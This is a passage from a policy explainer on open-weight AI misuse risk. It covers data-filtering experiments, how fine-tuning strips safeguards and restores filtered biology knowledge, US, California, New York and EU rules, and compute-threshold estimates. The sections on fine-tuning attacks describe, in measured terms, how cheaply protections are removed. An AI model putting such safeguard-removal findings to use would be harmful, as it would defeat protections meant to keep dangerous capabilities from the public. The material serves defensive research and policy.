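L is the model's error in predicting the next token, and ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights increases that error fastest. An ordinary step moves the weights against this direction, so the model gets better at predicting the text, while a suppression step moves them along it, so the model gets worse. The number η sets the step size, and c makes suppression steps three to five times larger in the main experiments.

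Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
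| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much text as document filtering alone. It barely affected the model's predictions of general text but harmed its biology answers somewhat more than document filtering did. The advantage also grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that cause concern are hundreds of times larger, though it is unknown whether the trend continues that far.

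The protection was still slight in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about as much text as 15 to 20 ordinary books, and only 0.01% of the model's training data. Every method in the table eventually failed. Token filtering also performed much worse here than in Rathi and Radford's experiment, so its benefit may depend heavily on the details of the setup.

These figures aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues tested whether much larger models could answer specific questions. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered model, and part of that skill is familiarity with how medical papers are written. A model could reach that point long before it could answer specific questions.

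Other researchers are trying to collect dangerous knowledge in one part of a model so that the developer can cut it out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to do this during the original training by reserving some weights for the dangerous subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to do it on a finished "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. The method moves hazardous knowledge into extra sub-networks that the developer can remove before delivery. A company could then keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted scientists and publish the reduced one. Both methods are experimental.

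### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts found in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why filtering worked for biological threats but had worked poorly against toxic language in earlier studies. A model can learn to be rude from almost any text, but it is unlikely to infer the details of an unusual laboratory technique from text that doesn't describe it.

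A stricter filter catches more dangerous documents but also removes more useful ones. In biology, a developer can accept a strict filter because most users will never need the specialist virology it removes. Those who do need it are mostly scientists, who could still get it from a hosted model.

In cybersecurity, the same documents are often both useful and dangerous. An explanation of a common programming error can help readers avoid it or exploit it. If a developer removed all such material from the training data, the model would write less secure code and be less help to defenders. It might still learn to attack, since finding a flaw draws on a general understanding of how programs work, and coding is one of the main things customers want from these models.

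Filtering training data also fails to stop a model from using information supplied with a hacking task, the same weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found with scientific abstracts. When GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox, it worked from security fixes that Mozilla had already published, so filtering its training data could not have kept the essential information from it.

This research has covered chemistry less than biology. Much of the knowledge relevant to chemical weapons is close to ordinary industrial chemistry, which suggests that filtering would remove more legitimate knowledge there than in virology.

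### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Developers already filter training data for models that work with DNA instead of language. Evo 2, an open model, learned from about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the units of the genetic code, from all domains of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

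Two groups then tested whether the ability returns when someone adds the missing data. Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect people (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025). The model got better at predicting viral sequences outside its training data, and did slightly better than chance at one task related to misuse.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that a little fine-tuning could partly undo the exclusion of viruses from Evo 2's training data. After fine-tuning on some viral species, the model could predict the sequences of close relatives about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data. It improved much less on more distant viruses, and hardly at all in one of two such tests. Its predictions of the effects of mutations recovered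 to nearly the level of a model trained without the exclusion, though they still matched laboratory measurements only weakly. Even before fine-tuning, Evo 2's internal signals contained some information relevant to the excluded viruses.

None of this shows that anyone could use Evo 2 to make a working virus, which would require laboratory skill as well as good predictions. But it weakens the argument that a shortage of data will hold attackers back. Scientists share virus sequences in public databases, so an attacker would not have to pay experts to write new material. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving out data slows or deters misuse of these models but doesn't block it. Restricting access to the most dangerous data would make the exclusion more effective, but that decision is up to database operators and governments, not model developers.

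### What a developer can do before publishing

A developer has the most control over a model before it publishes the weights. It can start by attacking its own model through fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The UK AI Security Institute calls such testing a crucial step before an open release.

Staged release, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, can reveal unexpected abilities and uses while the developer can still change its plans. It is less likely to reveal serious attackers, who can wait for the version that nobody monitors. It also protects people only if the developer is willing to stop the release. If the publication date is already fixed, the earlier stages do little more than delay full release.

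In cybersecurity, even a delay helps. AISI describes the lag of four to seven months between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, if they have access to the best closed models. The developer of an open model can extend that time by giving the model to security teams before releasing it, so they can look for and fix flaws in widely used software. Early access helps less in biology, because developing a vaccine or improving a hospital's defences usually takes much longer than patching a program.

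A developer can also publish a weaker version and keep the strongest one closed. Most of the benefits of open weights, such as private hosting and adaptation to local languages, don't depend on the most dangerous abilities. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web. But the weaker version may not stay weak. Further training can make a model much more capable, as it did for GLM-5.3, so a developer has to judge a version by what others could turn it into.

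Casper and colleagues discuss technical options between closed and open release. In a split deployment, most of the model runs on the user's computer while a few essential layers stay on the developer's server. This slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Another approach is to publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only with the developer's cooperation. However, current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and leading models are thousands of times larger.

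### What is ready to use

UK AISI's safeguards researchers rate two techniques among the most important: curating the training data, which reduces the risk, and auditing with full access to the model, which measures it. They describe these ratings as best guesses.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full-access audits, including fine-tuning tests | Ready | No agreed standard; a better attacker may get further |
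| Staged release and early access for defenders | Ready | Control ends when the weights are public |
| Document filtering for biology | Ready as one layer of protection | The model can still use dangerous text that a user supplies |
| Separate filters published with the model | Ready, for cooperative users | Anyone can switch them off |
| Token filtering and suppression during training | Experimental | Tests cover only small models and medical knowledge |
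| Removable parts | Experimental | Little evidence so far about determined attackers |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning and unlearning | Experimental | Outside testers repeatedly defeat them |
| Filtering for cyber misuse | Unsolved | Attack and defence need the same knowledge |

Separate filters are useful despite their weakness, because a company that hosts an open model can use one to stop its own customers from misusing the model. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, is a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

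Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found that few developers reported using even the methods that were ready. Six mentioned some safety-related data selection, in anything from a few sentences to a whole section. Only OpenAI reported fine-tuning tests, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some may have done more than they documented, and Z.AI and Mistral have since released models in stages.

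Developers also have little commercial reason to do more. They pay for the filtering and testing, and their models may perform somewhat worse, while the benefit goes mostly to people who will never be their customers. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers make outside checks harder by not promising legal protection to researchers who test safeguards in good faith.

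## Does the US government review open-weight models before release?

The US government has no regular process for reviewing open-weight models before release. President Trump created a voluntary review of advanced models in June 2026, but the version officials showed companies in August covers only closed models, according to press accounts. Officials reportedly planned to add open models once they reach the frontier, but no published text shows whether they did. CAISI has still tested at least one open model early, examining Kimi K3 with UK AISI shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights.

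The federal review covers hacking but not biological or chemical weapons. California and New York have passed laws that cover these weapons and treat open and closed models alike, but neither state checks models before release.

### What the June order set up

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Executive orders bind federal agencies, not companies. This one gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack and to choose a threshold score. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".

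The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Developers can't run secret tests, so they depend on the agencies to tell them how close a model is to the threshold, but the agencies need to share their assessments only "as appropriate".

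The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The company can also help choose these partners, who get the model early to make critical infrastructure more secure. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public release.

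In May, Trump had walked away from a draft that would have allowed 90 days for review, Tom's Hardware reported. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who has publicly championed open-weight AI, won the shorter period and kept the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

The order also forbids using its frontier-model section to create a mandatory licence or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. In July, a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" for the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government can still put heavy pressure on the developer of a closed model. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced Anthropic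 to take them off the market. Anthropic could withdraw them only because it had not published the weights.

The order does not mention open weights, and nothing in it excludes open models. It covers models based on their hacking ability, regardless of how their developers plan to release them. A company that planned to publish a model's weights could follow every step by keeping them private while the government tests the model, sharing them with trusted partners, and then publishing them. Z.AI and Mistral have both released models in similar stages without any US framework.

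Two other provisions of the order could reduce the harm from open models that are already public. The order sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Once a flaw is patched, attackers can't exploit it, whichever model they use. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, though investigators will have more trouble finding them when no company has a record of what they asked the model.

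### The version that companies saw

On 4 August, officials presented the finished framework to staff from leading AI companies. The White House doesn't plan to publish it, so the available information comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. Dahlkamp and colleagues heard about the exemption for open models from three people familiar with the policy. The evidence that the August version left out open models is fairly good, although all the sources are anonymous.

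The reported procedure suits closed models better than open-weight ones. The model would stay in a high-security environment for up to 30 days, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employee access. Officials asked companies to submit models nearly ready for release, and several agencies would share the review.

The exemption was unsettled from the start. In July, a senior official had already left open the possibility of further executive action on open-source models because of concerns about China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials at the August meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. On 12 August, WIRED reported that the administration was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House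 AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

No published text confirms that this happened. According to CBS News (2026), the White House finished the framework in August and was still keeping it secret on 10 September. A day earlier, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted the White House to release it. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, even though those developers had the most at stake in the exemption.

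Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because if the tests were public, developers could train their models to look weak on them, and attackers might learn something from the tasks. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

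### Is there a good reason to exempt open models?

The administration has a political reason to exempt open-weight models from review. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that it wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* read the exemption as a possible sign that the administration wanted more American open models. A review could delay an American release while Chinese developers carried on as before.

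Chinese companies were also unlikely to join a voluntary American process. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Since most of the leading open models are Chinese, even a framework without the exemption would leave most of them unreviewed.

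That limits what a review could achieve, but an American company could probably accept a voluntary delay of up to 30 days without much commercial harm. Z.AI and Mistral compete for the same customers, and both accepted delays of two or three weeks before publishing their latest weights.

It is also unclear whether the exemption helps American developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies. Nolan reports a different worry, that customers will prefer closed models, which they would see as approved by the government. Banks and hospitals are among the most likely users of open weights but are cautious about security, so the lack of an official test could make them less willing to use an American open model.

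Small developers have a better case. A startup may not have a high-security environment or staff to spare for a month of meetings with several agencies. OpenAI has proposed mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, which The Decoder said would favour large, well-funded companies. But a capability threshold already exempts developers of weak models. Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI all publish open weights and can afford a review. For a startup like Arcee, the government could supply the secure computers and do the testing itself.

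Open models don't match the best American closed models, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, but they are not far behind. This weakens the remaining argument against a review, which is that open models are not yet dangerous enough to need one. On Amazon's private software test, the open-weight Ergo scored 65.4, beating the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 (55.3) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8). That test measures ordinary software work, but hacking has followed the same pattern. Less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which came close to it at writing exploits.

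The lag is a good argument for a review threshold but a poor one for exempting open models, because those below the threshold would escape review anyway. The exemption affects only open models above the threshold, which are the kind officials wanted to see before release.

Whether open models qualify for review therefore depends largely on whether the threshold is fixed or rises as models improve. If the NSA sets it at a particular level of hacking ability, open models will reach it some months after closed ones. If "state-of-the-art" means "among the best at the time", an open model that always trails by six months will never qualify, even when it has all the abilities that alarmed officials in an earlier closed model. The term "frontier-level" in the change that WIRED reported is ambiguous in the same way. A fixed threshold makes more sense for preventing misuse, because a model that can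 break into a hospital's unpatched software is just as dangerous to that hospital when a better model exists.

The main argument against the exemption is that nobody can take back published weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that open models become harder to control for this reason as they grow more capable, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one because it is the last chance to act on what testers find.

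A government review of a closed model would show fairly little about how safe it would be to release an open model with the same abilities, because only the closed model keeps its system-level safeguards. Reviewers would need to test the open model without its safeguards and after fine-tuning, as NIST's draft guidelines recommend.

This kind of review could not stop a release, because the developer would still decide whether to publish the model. But it could give defenders a head start if the clearinghouse used the model to find and patch flaws before the weights were public. Including open models above the threshold would delay willing developers by a few weeks and bring a modest benefit, so the exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. The commercial case for it is better, but the worry about "government-approved" closed models weakens that case too.

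### What covers biology and chemistry?

The June order doesn't mention biology or chemistry, and its benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. The "national security risks" in the August framework could include weapons, but nobody has published a definition of the term.

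Other federal measures cover parts of the problem. CAISI tests some models for biological misuse, but its study of GLM-5.2 used weights that were already public. NIST's draft guidelines cover chemical and biological misuse but are voluntary. Federal criminal law bans developing biological and chemical weapons. The ban applies to a person who misuses a model for this, but it would be very hard to apply to a developer who published a general-purpose model without intending it to be used for weapons.

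The AI Action Plan recommends a control on buying synthetic DNA, a later step than the release of a model. Research institutions with federal funding would have to use suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Openness does not weaken this control, because screening works the same way whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. The control does not address chemical weapons, and an attacker who isn't at a federally funded institution might find a supplier that doesn't screen.

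None of these measures requires anyone to test an open model for biological or chemical uplift before publishing it. The federal government has thus concentrated its review on cyber misuse, where the public evidence of danger is strongest but defenders can also recover fastest, by patching.

### California and New York

State legislators have been more willing to impose duties. In 2024, California nearly enacted a much stricter law, SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) at a cost above $100 million. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling mass casualties or very costly cyberattacks.

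The bill was difficult for open-weight developers because they would also have had to take reasonable care over modified copies, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Removing refusals costs far less than that, so the original developer would have remained responsible for most versions without safeguards. An earlier draft also required developers to be able to shut a model down, which alarmed open-model developers, and legislators narrowed this duty to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

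Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but mostly requires disclosure. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model when releasing it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

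SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. The only adjustment is that the requirement to describe protections against theft covers only unreleased weights. The incident-reporting rule may have little practical effect on open-weight developers, because they may learn of an attack only from the news, or never learn that their model played a part.

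New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million, which could have affected open-weight developers who train on stronger models' outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that legislators bring it close to SB 53, and they dropped the ban on risky releases. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

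| | Federal review, as reported in August 2026 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Based on the same two figures |
| Open weights | Exempt | Same duties as closed models | Same duties as closed models |
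| Misuse covered | Hacking | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Close to California's |
| Main duty | None, because the review is voluntary | Publish safety information and report incidents within 15 days | Similar, with 72 hours for incidents |
| Power to stop a release | No | No | No |

The state laws and the federal review cover almost entirely different things. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological and chemical weapons, which the June order does not mention. The definition also includes cyberattacks that a model carries out largely by itself, but it may not cover the classic case of misuse, in which a person closely directs an open model through a break-in.

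The compute threshold probably excludes many capable open models. A standard estimate of training compute is:

*FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training text*

DeepSeek reported that V3, its main model of late 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold. Newer models use more computing power, and the law also counts the developer's own fine-tuning. But open-weight developers try to get good results from less computing power, and training on a stronger model's outputs helps them do so. A rule based on compute will therefore miss some open models that are as capable as the closed ones it covers. A capability test like the NSA's would catch them if it applied to open models.

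### Could Congress replace the state laws?

The Trump administration wants federal AI rules to override, or pre-empt, state ones. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a unified federal approach because it regards the spread of state AI laws as a barrier to innovation, according to WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pillsbury (2026) reports that in June a bipartisan group released a discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily pre-empt certain state laws. The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, though that law has little to do with weapons or hacking.

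Recommendations and drafts don't change state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Congress would have to pre-empt these laws by statute, or a court would have to strike them down. If Congress pre-empted both without imposing its own duties, no law written for frontier models would require an American developer to disclose how it assessed an open model's misuse risk.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to join an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. The department would then test frontier models while also helping to publish open ones through its Genesis programme. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors, would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian control. Trahan told Nolan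 that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

Mandatory testing would let the government hold back an open model before anyone can download it, a power the June order rules out. It would also conflict most directly with the administration's wish for American open models to spread. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, already calls the voluntary framework a "de facto licensing regime", though it has so far required nothing for open models.

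## What does the EU AI Act exempt open-source models from, and when does the exemption end?

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators, giving documentation to companies that build products on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

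That threshold is a poor guide to the risk of misuse. At least one open model that did well in hacking tests is probably close to it, and models that work with DNA are mostly outside these rules, whatever their size.

### Which duties fall away

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems from the whole Act unless the Act classes them as high-risk, they do something it bans, or they have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) give general-purpose models much narrower exemptions.

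| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
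| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Does not apply | Required |

Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The legislators' argument that published models are already fairly transparent doesn't extend to copyright, because a file of weights reveals little about what text went into the training or whether the developer had the right to use it.

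None of the five ordinary duties requires a developer to find out whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, so the exemption removes little direct protection against misuse. But it does leave regulators with less information. Without the exemption, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, could ask for technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model, including the test results.

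The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### What counts as open source

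The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who qualifies for the exemption. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The licence has to let anyone obtain the model, use it, change it and pass it on, including in modified form. If one of these rights is missing, the developer loses the exemption. The guidelines give four examples of terms that would disqualify a licence:

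- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on distributing the model
- a requirement for extra permission above a certain number of users
- a requirement for a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Amazon's Ergo probably fails this test, because companies with high revenue need a separate agreement before they can sell access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model is therefore not necessarily exempt.

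The developer also can't charge for the model, and the European Commission interprets charging broadly. It counts offering the model free to academics while charging commercial users, requiring users to buy support, and hosting the model only on a site that charges for access or shows paid advertisements. Requiring users to hand over personal data also counts, unless the developer needs the data purely for security. Optional paid services don't count, so a company can publish its weights and also sell API access, as many open-weight developers do, or sell a premium version with more features.

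Finally, the developer must publish the weights, a description of the architecture and enough information for others to use the model. The usage information must at a minimum cover the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. A developer could meet this requirement without mentioning any test of dangerous capabilities.

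### Can the licence forbid weapons work?

A model whose licence restricts dangerous uses can probably still qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions. The European Commission is more flexible than the Open Source Initiative and accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly single out particular groups.

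Clauses against developing chemical or biological weapons, or against breaking into computers without the owner's permission, should pass easily. A ban on all security testing or all virology would be harder to defend, because it would stop much legitimate work to prevent a little harm. A ban on users from a particular country would probably fail as discriminatory.

Some legal doubt remains, because another paragraph of the same guidelines allows restrictions on use only if they concern attribution or the terms for sharing the model. The more specific passage on safety is the better guide to how the Commission will act, but the Court could take a stricter view.

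The guidelines also let a developer verify users before they download a model, provided the checks don't unfairly discriminate. But the licence must still allow everyone who passes the check to give the model to others, so one approved user could legally post it on a site with no checks. Verification might slow the model's initial spread, and a weapons clause might help a developer persuade a hosting site to remove a version built for attacks, but neither would stop a determined attacker.

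### How a model comes to pose systemic risk

A general-purpose model has systemic risk under the Act if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

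Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider before it designates a model, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, input and output types, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. The Act presumes a wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This measure suits hosted services better than open weights, which people can download and share without registering with the developer.

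Designation could in principle cover an efficient open model that is unusually good at hacking. But the developer's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, and if the weights are already public by then, copies will stay in circulation.

The EU's notification rule works better for open models than the American review because it applies much earlier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The AI Office could therefore learn about a model months before anyone can download it. In the American review, officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready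 for release.

Recital 112 of the Act says early notice to the Commission is especially important when a developer plans an open-source release, because the measures needed to comply may be harder to carry out afterwards. A developer that learns of a problem during training can still filter the data, plan more tests or decide to keep the model closed. The rule requires only notice, and the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to publish.

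### Arguing against the presumption

A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model is an exception. The developer must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts, and its arguments must clearly call the presumption into question. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission agrees, the duties stop, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

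According to the European Commission, a developer cannot use its safeguards to argue that a model poses no systemic risk, though the safeguards can help the developer meet its duties later. This is sensible for open models, since users can often remove the safeguards.

The comparison with "the most advanced models" is more troublesome because the Commission expects that level of ability to rise as models improve. When a developer contests the presumption, the Commission considers whether the model is among the most advanced at that time, partly by looking at how far its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

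Open models usually trail the best closed ones by several months. A developer could therefore exceed the compute threshold but avoid the duties by showing that its model is well behind the leaders, even if the model had all the capabilities that worried regulators in a leading model a year earlier. The American review may have the same problem, but it is less serious in the EU because the developer has to notify the Commission and persuade it.

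### Estimating the compute

The standard estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token, with two used to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how the weights should change.

"Active" parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. The guidelines give the formula for dense models, which use all of their parameters for each token. Most leading open models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of theirs. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Putting 671 billion into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold, but the real figure is about a third of the threshold.

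The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with two open models from 2026, using their developers' figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 94% |

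These are minimum figures because they cover only the main training run. The European Commission also counts later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private training data, including discarded samples. V4-Pro would need only about 6% more computing to cross the threshold, so its real total may well be above it. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so an acceptable estimate could put V4-Pro above or below the threshold.

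Further training by the same developer counts toward the model's total training compute. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, so under the guidelines the two are stages of one model. A developer could publish the weights of a model below the compute threshold, keep training it, and cross the threshold with a later version when the earlier weights are already public.

Developers can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia processors. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed. At that rate, 4,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 59 days, and newer chips would take less time. Large 4 could therefore plausibly be above the threshold.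 If it is, an open-source licence would not exempt Mistral from any of the duties.

### Does the threshold track capability?

The Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute tracks how dangerous a model is only loosely. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short hacking tasks, is close to that threshold. A total slightly above it would require DeepSeek to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, even though the model would be no more dangerous than if the total were slightly below and the Act did not presume systemic risk.

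Distillation widens the gap between a model's counted compute and its abilities. A developer that trains a model on a stronger model's answers must count the compute used for that training and for generating any answers that aren't public, but not the compute used to build the stronger model. The new model can therefore gain abilities that took far more compute to develop than its developer has to count.

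The threshold also does little to regulate modified copies. The European Commission treats someone who modifies another developer's model as responsible for the new version only if the change is significant, and suggests that a significant change is one that uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, the heaviest fine-tuning used 300 million tokens on models trained with 550 billion, or about 0.05% of the original compute. Someone who publishes an "uncensored" version of a model will therefore almost never take on its developer's duties.

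The threshold can also be too low. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months, many more than the handful at the frontier. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it.

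Raising the compute threshold would keep the law focused on the most advanced models, but it would free open models from the duties first, because they tend to use less compute. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be far above all three models in the table. A better rule for misuse would keep a compute threshold as a simple way to decide which models need testing, then base the duties on the results. The Commission could move towards this without a new law, since the Act lets it change the threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts.

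### Biological models

The systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from a text prompt. These criteria are only indicators, and the deciding test is whether the model can competently do a wide range of tasks.

Specialised biological models will usually fail this test. The guidelines don't discuss them, but under them a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to predict weather or simulate physical systems isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Evo 2 is a close parallel, since its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, which implies roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than 20 times the Commission's indicator, but Evo 2 generates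 DNA sequences, not language or images.

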